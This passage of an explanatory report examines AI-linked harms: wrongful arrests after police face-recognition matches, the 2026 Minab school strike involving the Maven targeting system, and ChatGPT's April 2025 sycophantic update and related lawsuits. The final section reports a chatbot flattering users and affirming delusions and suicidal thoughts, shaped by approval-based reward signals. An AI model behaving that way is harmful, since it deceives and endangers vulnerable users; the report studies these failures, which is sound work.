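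Strict settings are still better. Moving the threshold from one false match in 1,000 to one in 100,000 removes 99% of the errors, so roughly 40 times fewer get past both the software and the reviewer, even though reviewers do worse on those that remain. This means reviewers are weakest in the cases that reach a detective. Edakoth and colleagues used single pairs of sharp, passport-style photos, and they expect larger databases to contain closer lookalikes than theirs did.

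Training does not always make people better at comparing faces. In a 2018 experiment that Fitzgerald cites, novices got 19% of face comparisons wrong. Professionals who did more than fifty comparisons a day got 10% wrong, but those who did ten or fewer got 24% wrong.

Volunteers in the Edakoth study did not know what the software had decided, whereas police reviewers usually do. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) tested the effect of knowing in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, using three experiments in which people judged pairs of faces already labelled on screen with terms such as "same" or "different". Accuracy fell whenever the label was wrong. The labels were right on 60% of trials, wrong on 20% and unresolved on the rest, and people followed them even when told to ignore them, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. This tendency to rely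 too heavily on automated output is called automation bias.

A more realistic test gave more mixed results. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed people the actual output of a system that was right on every pair of faces. Compared with people who saw the system's similarity score, those who saw only its yes-or-no answer leaned towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. But nobody was as accurate as the system, so everybody overruled it at least once when it was right.

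*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports the experiment closest to police work. The researchers showed 149 Americans a real surveillance image beside three candidates, all presumably innocent, and randomly assigned each candidate a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the person in the image on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.21 for the candidate with the highest confidence score and 3.20 for the one with the lowest. Yet the scores had no effect on whom participants finally named, and each candidate got about a third of the choices.

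A second task randomly assigned each candidate a biographical detail. The candidate said to have committed similar crimes drew 51% of the identifications, against 26% for the one supposedly in prison at the time and 23% for the one said to have served in the Coast Guard. A criminal record therefore influenced participants' decisions, while a machine's score had influenced only their impressions. This comparison is shaky because the first task used white faces and the second used Black faces, and most participants failed an attention check. About three quarters of participants identified one of three innocent men in the first task and 57% did in the second, which seems more worrying.

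None of these experiments tested witnesses with a line-up, so the case against line-ups after a face search rests on an argument about resemblance. A line-up typically contains the suspect and five "fillers" whom police know to be innocent. If the suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, a witness who guesses will pick him one time in six. But a face search selects the suspect because he resembles the culprit, so he will probably stand out. The psychologist Gary Wells told The Washington Post that witnesses are "of course" going to pick him.

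Fitzgerald contrasts face searches with fingerprint searches. An innocent person whom police find through a fingerprint is not especially likely to look like the culprit, so a witness who picks him adds new evidence. After a face search, the witness largely repeats the comparison the software already made. Witnesses make mistakes even without this problem. In field studies covering 6,734 line-ups, they picked a person known to be innocent 24% of the time.

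### Arrests since Williams

Williams's case was the first to become public, but not the first to happen. In 2026, Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, listed 14 people whom American police had wrongly arrested between 2019 and 2025 after a false match. At least seven of the arrests followed line-ups of the kind Fitzgerald warns about.

Police could often have avoided the wrongful arrest by comparing the person's appearance with the suspect's. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 although he had full sleeves of tattoos and the man in the photo did not. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. They held her for 11 hours, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Trevis Williams,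 whom New York police arrested in April 2025, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect.

Others were arrested for crimes committed far from where they lived. In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that she spent six months in jail and is suing for $10 million. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma also spent six months in jail, over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to an e-mail list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face recognition search and replied with her name. The bank told police in the first county that the name came from face recognition. It told police in two other counties only that someone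 had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case, without mentioning face recognition.

Better software would not have prevented every such arrest. Miami police jailed Jason Vernau for three days in 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had correctly identified him in the bank's video, but the bank had sent the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing his own $1,500 cheque.

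Nobody knows how many people have been wrongfully arrested after face recognition matches. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine by March 2026, fewer than the ACLU, whose own list omits at least one case, Alain Vizcay Osorio's in Kentucky. Only seven states explicitly require police by law to disclose that they used the software. Some innocent people may also have pleaded guilty. Williams's lawyer told Fortune (2024) that people charged on the basis of a scan and a line-up often face heavy pressure to plead guilty.

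Most of the known victims are Black. Federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. The most accurate programs now show very small differences, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication, but a police department may not use one of them.

### Departments that ignored their own rules

The Washington Post investigated how often police arrest people on a face recognition match without independent evidence. It identified 75 departments that used the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. The records from 17 departments had too little detail to judge. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own written policies. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

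The violations look routine. The figure is for departments, not arrests, so two thirds of arrests were not necessarily improper. The sample also leaves out departments that keep poor records or refused to share them, and those may well be worse.

In St. Louis, detective Matthew Shute had a blurry image of a hooded man in a surgical mask who had beaten a security guard. He studied the video and canvassed homeless shelters, and months later he tried face recognition software, which returned Christopher Gatlin among several candidates. Under city policy, the results should not be the sole basis for any decision. The guard, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing, first pointed to another man's photo. He chose Gatlin after a second detective told him to imagine both men in stocking caps. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. A judge had thrown out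 the guard's identification, and Shute had agreed in court that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

Some officers may not know they are breaking a rule. In November 2026 Britain's police inspectorate found that some investigators did not realise facial recognition results were intelligence rather than evidence (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). In Reason's terms this is a mistake, and training might fix it. Training will do less for a detective who knows the policy but is certain he has the right suspect.

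### The case for the tool

Police credit face recognition with solving cases that would otherwise have gone cold. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, federal investigators combined it with phone location data and social media posts, and the wider investigation produced more than 1,200 convictions. Supporters can also point out that eyewitness identification, the older method, is unreliable. Mistaken witnesses contributed to 986 of the wrongful convictions American courts have overturned since 1989, and most of those cases did not involve software.

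These are reasonable arguments for using the software to generate leads, but much weaker ones for arresting people on a match, because the Capitol investigators took steps that the St. Louis detectives did not. No one can calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest, since few departments record their searches and no independent study has tested the software on the kind of images police use.

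### Detroit's rules and whether they worked

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and in June 2024 agreed to rules that the ACLU calls the strictest in the country. Officers may not arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up, and may not build a line-up from a match alone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facial Recognition Use Limited by Detroit Cops Due to Settlement* (2024). Fitzgerald adds that the police directive limits searches to serious crimes, bars low-quality images and requires officers to disclose when the candidate's photo was taken. The city also agreed to train officers and audit its cases back to 2017, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years (MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*).

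The ban on relying on a match plus a line-up addresses a factor in all three of Detroit's known wrongful arrests, since line-ups contributed to each of them. A vaguer rule might not have helped. The police chief told Metro Times that the department had raised its standards after Williams was misidentified. If it did so before 2023, as his words suggest, the higher standards did not prevent Woodruff's arrest.

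No one has published error rates from before and after the change. Yu and Wessler list three wrongful arrests in Detroit between July 2019 and February 2023 and none since. At the earlier rate of about three in four years, one would expect two more in the next three years, with about a one in ten chance of none. The lack of new cases is mildly encouraging, but Detroit may be running fewer searches, and wrongful arrests can take years to come to light, as Kimberlee Williams's did.

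Elsewhere, courts are starting to put pressure on police to follow the rules. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Osorio in 2024 for a cheque fraud at a bank, though he was not there at the time. The Washington Post had found four uncorroborated arrests by the same department, and the local prosecutor said that officers must be able "to use common sense". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that at this stage the detective could not claim the immunity that often shields officials from such suits.

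## The missile strike on a school in Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, to help choose and rank targets. As with police face recognition, people had to approve what the software suggested. Officials and experts still disagree about how much the software contributed, and the Pentagon has not published its findings.

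### What is known about the strike

The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), according to Air Force Times, and its building had once belonged to the base. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from Just Security, cites satellite images that show the school being separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up, watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The school also had a website.

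Strong evidence indicates that the missiles were American. Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public sources, located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base that day. Munitions experts found that photographed fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, and only the United States is known to have used Tomahawks in this war. According to ProPublica, President Trump said on 7 March, without offering evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". Four days later, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) cited an official who said a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault. The US government has never formally accepted responsibility.

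Much less is certain about how the military chose the target, because nearly all the information comes from unnamed officials. Their early accounts differed. One person told the Washington Post (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list. Later accounts mostly agree that military records still listed the school as part of the IRGC base.

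The number of missiles is also disputed. Just Security describes three strikes. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. A United Nations (UN) fact-finding mission counted two missiles. Nobody has said publicly whether planners had fixed all the launches in advance or someone could have stopped the later ones.

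### The differing death tolls

There is no final death toll. The UN mission's figure is 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Newsweek's O'Connor (2026) gives 156 in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Most of the higher figures come from Iranian state media, which news organisations quote differently. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives 168 dead in total, whereas Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, gives 168 children and 14 adults.

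| Source of the figure | Dead | Children among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O'Connor | 156 | 120 |
| UN mission | 157 | 123 |
| Bowman and colleagues | At least 165 | Not stated |
| Iranian state media, quoted by Associated Press | 168 | Most |
| Iranian state media, quoted by the Washington Post | At least 175 | Many |
| Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen | 182 | 168 |

The figure 168 is given both as the total and as the number of children, probably because somebody confused the two. The UN mission's count is the most useful because it comes from neither side in the war, but it may also change.

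### How a site becomes a target

The process starts with the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, which keeps MIDB, a database of foreign military sites. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

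Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, has built up its target list over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise the entries. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the base in Minab would have been a "deliberate target", meaning one that planners select well before a war.

Maven turns such information into plans. It combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports on one screen, suggests targets, and helps staff rank them and choose weapons. It also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. Albergotti reports that planning steps now take minutes instead of hours or days.

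In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers recheck each planned target. If something seems odd, they can ask for image-analysis software to compare old and new satellite pictures. A commander then decides, with advice from a military lawyer. Commanders can also order target vetting, a separate check of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder describes this as optional.

### Where the checks failed

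The Defense Intelligence Agency's entry for the school was about ten years out of date. According to Just Security, Central Command officers reportedly based their coordinates on it without checking it against current images. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the images used were seven years old. If so, they were taken around 2019, about three years after the fence went up, and should have shown it. Newer images alone might therefore not have saved the school, because someone also had to question what the building was.

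According to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry. In Reason's terms, the outdated entry and the unconnected tool were latent conditions.

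Commanders reportedly had a later chance to catch the error. The software used to develop targets displayed alerts calling for old intelligence to be re-verified, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises earlier CNN reporting. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

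If that is true, it probably violated US doctrine, which requires current target data. But the alerts apparently warned only that the intelligence was old, not that the building might be a school. Old target data are also common. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some were 10 or 20 years old. Commanders who saw the same alert on many targets may have stopped treating it as a reason to wait.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have spotted the school, but they did not assess the site. Bloomberg, as summarised by EconoTimes, linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* notes that US forces had in recent years used several intelligence sources and teams that advised on a target's civilian surroundings.

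These layers of defence were less independent than they look. A planner, a lawyer and a commander who rely on the same database entry will all miss an error in it. The checks on Robert Williams's arrest also failed together, because each depended on his resemblance to the thief. At Minab, an internet search would have provided separate evidence, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

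### What the tempo implies for review time

The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators' time for reviewing targets is "exceedingly small". No public source gives the time spent on the Minab site or the number of reviewers.

This calculation assumes that there were exactly 1,000 targets and that American staff reviewed all of them, although Israel also took part in the campaign. It also assumes that they did all the work in the last 24 or 48 hours before the strikes, that one reviewer checked each target once, that all checks took equally long, and that the same number of reviewers was on duty around the clock with no other work. With *R* reviewers on duty and a window of *H* hours, each target gets *R* × *H* × 60 / 1,000 minutes.

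| Reviewers on duty | 24-hour window | 48-hour window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 144 minutes |

Dividing a day by 1,000 targets gives less than a minute and a half each, but this is the real review time only if one person checked every target. Spending an hour on each would take 1,000 hours of work, which about 42 people working 12-hour shifts could finish in 48 hours. That is few for a military in which, according to Albergotti, thousands of people gather intelligence and build target lists.

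The true figure could be higher or lower. Several targets may lie in one compound, which makes checking faster, and staff had years to examine sites on the standing list. But a target needs legal and operational checks as well as a check of the intelligence, and reviewers had other duties.

The school was hit within hours of the war's start, so any rush in choosing it happened before the fighting. The planning was also less tightly coupled than Knight Capital's trading, where staff had minutes to respond. A commander who doubted the building's entry on the target list could have delayed that strike for a day, though this would have lost some of the surprise, so the pace was partly a choice. Maven made a fast pace easier to choose because it sped up the listing of targets, but a longer list also needs more checking.

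### Whether AI caused the strike

Bloomberg's October 2026 investigation contains the best evidence that AI contributed. According to EconoTimes' summary, people involved in the internal review said that Maven had included the school site in its recommendations for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Such overtrust would be automation bias, which experiments have also found in people who match faces. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) also reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets.

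Other officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the strike probably reflected a human error common in wartime. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones it has known about for years. In their view, human analysts missed the school, and AI could have helped find it.

Bloomberg's account deserves somewhat more weight. Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike, and much of the article describes how the military normally handles such a target. Bloomberg's sources had taken part in reviewing this one. But they were anonymous too, and outsiders cannot check what they said. Officials may also prefer to blame software for a decision that people made, or blame people to protect a program they value.

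The two accounts could both be true. People may have left a false entry in the database, and Maven may then have passed it on as a recommendation. Just Security warns that this could give an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence". A reviewer might mistake the recommendation for independent confirmation of the database entry it was based on.

Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war largely worked as programmed. That could be true even if Bloomberg is right, because a program that ranks sites from a database will rank a mislabelled site too.

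Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he does not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). He said the military's use of Claude did not break the company's rules, because a human makes the final decision. Retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final decision. That matters for deciding who is responsible, but a person's approval adds little protection if that person relies on the same false entry as the machine.

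Reports also differ on what Claude did in the wider campaign. The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti says it summarised documents. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "target identification", among other tasks. None of these reports shows that Claude helped choose the school.

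If the database entry had been correct, planners would have taken the school off the list, according to the experts Albergotti consulted. Maven would also have been unlikely to recommend it. Without Maven, the entry would still have been wrong and the base would still have been a likely target. US forces made a similar error without Maven in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map. But slower planning without Maven might have produced a shorter list for the first day, possibly without the school, or left more time to check the list.

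The outdated entry and the decision not to verify it therefore explain the strike better than AI does. Maven probably sped the error along and made it look better supported. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) applies a loose standard in classing the strike as an AI incident because the military reportedly used Claude, although it is uncertain how. The strike is an AI-linked accident only if Maven's recommendation influenced the people who approved the target, as Bloomberg's sources suggest it did.

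### The Patriot deaths of 2003

US forces had previously killed people after trusting a machine's classification. The Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can shoot them down. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It also received no reply from the jet's transponder, which should have identified the jet as friendly.

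Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

In both the Tornado shootdown and the Minab strike, people acted on a wrong classification when the information that would have corrected it did not reach them. The missing information was the transponder's reply in 2003 and the analyst's note in 2026. The Patriot crew had only about a minute to act. The planners of the Minab strike had at least a day and probably much longer, but extra time does not help much if reviewers spend it looking at the same wrong entry.

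### The UN mission and the unpublished inquiry

The UN mission's report, published on 17 September 2026, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by accident during an attack on the base. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding that the United States acted "wilfully", in this case meaning recklessly, and that the failure to identify the school was "beyond mere negligence".

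The mission noted that credible civil society organisations considered failures of verification, including outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation. It did not find that anyone knew the building was a school. In Reason's terms, the strike was a mistake and not a slip, because the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen. It could still be a crime if someone was reckless, meaning that they took a serious risk without wanting the harm.

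Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. Just Security argues that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and that an error based on stale data falls well short of that standard. It considers a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic, and argues that commanders are unlikely to be criminally responsible unless somebody specifically warned them of the misclassification. The reported alerts about old data strengthen the case against commanders, but are less specific than such a warning. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings.

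The Pentagon's inquiry has moved slowly. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. A general from outside Central Command led an investigation and submitted findings in April. On 19 May, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

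Central Command then held on to the findings. A US official told Cohen that the command needed to examine the case further because the failures went back years and involved many layers. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that officials planned to wait until after the 3 November midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

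The secrecy also affected people inside the military. One of Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the investigation. Only a handful of officers could see the interviews with those involved, which could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes avoid similar mistakes. By the end of the war's first month, the campaign had hit 13,000 targets.

### Using more AI to check the intelligence

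Central Command changed its procedures before the inquiry became public. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

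Using AI to check targets makes sense because it can bring in evidence from outside the database. A program that compared the Minab entry with the school's website, a business listing or a recent satellite image would have had a good chance of finding the discrepancy. It could also check every target on a long list, which a small team may not be able to do.

But an alert only helps if somebody acts on it, and commanders had reportedly bypassed alerts before this strike. A rule that blocks a strike until a named person has resolved the conflict would be stronger than another on-screen warning. The new checks could also encourage a different form of automation bias, because reviewers may take the absence of an alert as proof that a target is safe to hit. Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases, so a false entry can remain there for the next user.

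No published test has measured how often the new checks catch or miss a misidentified building. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result after a strike. The military finished two basic stages of damage assessment for Minab within a week. Cohen's sources said that the third stage, a full review of the intelligence, almost always follows a noteworthy strike but had not begun four months later. A US official said that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review.

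## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and deaths linked to chatbots

In April 2025, the American company OpenAI updated its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked, and users liked answers that agreed with them. In the earlier cases, investigators could usually find something that was wrong beforehand, such as an outdated database entry or an unlawful formula, but here nothing malfunctioned. Of the eight cases, this is therefore the clearest example of an unintended outcome.

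Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring answers to look good to the people who rate them, without improving the answers. This can be harmless, as when a chatbot praises a silly business plan, but it is dangerous when the chatbot affirms a user's delusions or suicidal thoughts.

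By December 2026, dozens of lawsuits blamed ChatGPT for deaths and other harm to users. In the best known, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, allege that it encouraged him to kill himself. Adam died on 11 April 2025, according to the family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026). The update came two weeks later, so it cannot have caused his death. But he used an earlier version of the same model, GPT-4o, and OpenAI staff had already been discussing the model's risk of sycophancy.

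### How approval became a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. Engineers first train a base model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

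The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

Changes that look good alone can do harm together. Suppose, for example, that the reward signals score an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the balance by 1.2 points towards flattery.

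| Changes included | Honest answer's lead | Answer that training favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.0 | Honest |
| Any one | 1.8 | Honest |
| Any two | 0.6 | Honest |
| All three | −0.6 | Flattering |

OpenAI believes that the changes in the April 2025 update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, an engineer who tested each change separately would have seen no problem. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not give figures for how much each change contributed.

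OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was published a few days earlier and had much less detail. In it, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer Simon Willison had criticised that post as thin, but Willison (2025) compared the second to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI is frank about its errors in the second post, but the post is still the company's own account, unlike the NTSB's reports on Uber and Tesla.

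### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI checked the combined model in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Nothing that blocked the launch | They mostly looked for harm by malicious users, though some covered suicide and health |
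| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It measured approval, which flattery can increase |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction |

The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it used the same kind of evidence as the training. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably do well in a trial that counts them. The checks before Robert Williams's arrest had the same flaw, since the examiner and the security guard both relied on the resemblance that had led to the software's false match.

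The expert testers offered a more independent check, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. Some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a vague impression was enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". In Reason's terms, the launch decision was a mistake, while the flattery was an unplanned effect of the training.

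OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The new version was in full use for only about four days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

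### The Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that their son first used ChatGPT for help with homework, and that over several months it came to validate his most self-destructive thoughts and help him plan his death. According to Courthouse News, they say ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". The *First Amended Complaint* therefore includes claims of defective design and failure to warn.

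The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that advised the family's lawyers, summarises the allegations in its *Litigation Case Study*. ChatGPT allegedly mentioned suicide six times more than Adam did, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and kept asking follow-up questions rather than ending the conversation, even as self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold.

The comparison of mentions is limited evidence, because a chatbot's answers are usually longer than a user's messages, and an answer that recommends a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. The flags matter more. If OpenAI's systems were marking Adam's messages as dangerous and nothing followed, the company failed to act on its own warnings, much as Knight Capital did with its 97 unread e-mails. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family also alleges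 OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company mainly argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product, because its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent.

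OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them secret. The two sides' claims are partly compatible, because a chatbot could recommend help a hundred times and still, in other messages, agree with the thoughts the user needed help with.

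### What the courts have decided

By early December 2026, no reported ruling had settled whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others and paused them all until a coordinating judge could take over (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, and Matthew Raine opposed it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the first eight cases concerned deaths, and those who died were aged 16 to 48.

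The coordinating judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

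OpenAI's liability depends largely on whether ChatGPT is treated as a product or a service. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which this rule does not apply. In a case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, a court allowed the plaintiffs to treat the chatbot as a product because their claims concerned its design, according to eDiscovery Today (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit against OpenAI over two deaths. The ruling allows the case to continue but does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

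Some plaintiffs dispute that the sycophancy was unintended. Seven suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Eight state attorneys general sued in October 2026. They cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

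The April episode does not fit that theory well, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But the company had known for some time that GPT-4o might be sycophantic, and it had no launch test for sycophancy. Even when a company did not plan a trait, it has less reason to look for it if the trait is profitable.

Not every suit is about sycophancy. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who blame their daughter's death on the chatbot's advice about reducing her epilepsy medicine. If they are right, the main problem was dangerous advice.

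### How agreement can feed on itself

Suppose someone tells a chatbot late at night that nobody would miss them. A sycophantic model responds with sympathy and treats the belief as reasonable. The person feels understood and writes more, adding reasons for despair. The model bases its next answer on the conversation so far, including those reasons and its own earlier agreement, so it is likely to agree again. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány et al., 2025) describes this as a feedback loop in which the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs. The chatbot is available all night, whereas a friend might get worried and call somebody, or go to bed.

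On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. People who rely on the chatbot for hours therefore get the least reliable protection.

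Memory of earlier chats could extend the loop from one conversation to the next. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The problem was also older than the April update. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, cites press reports that ChatGPT had reinforced people's delusions, and argues that the update made an existing pattern much worse.

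### What researchers have measured

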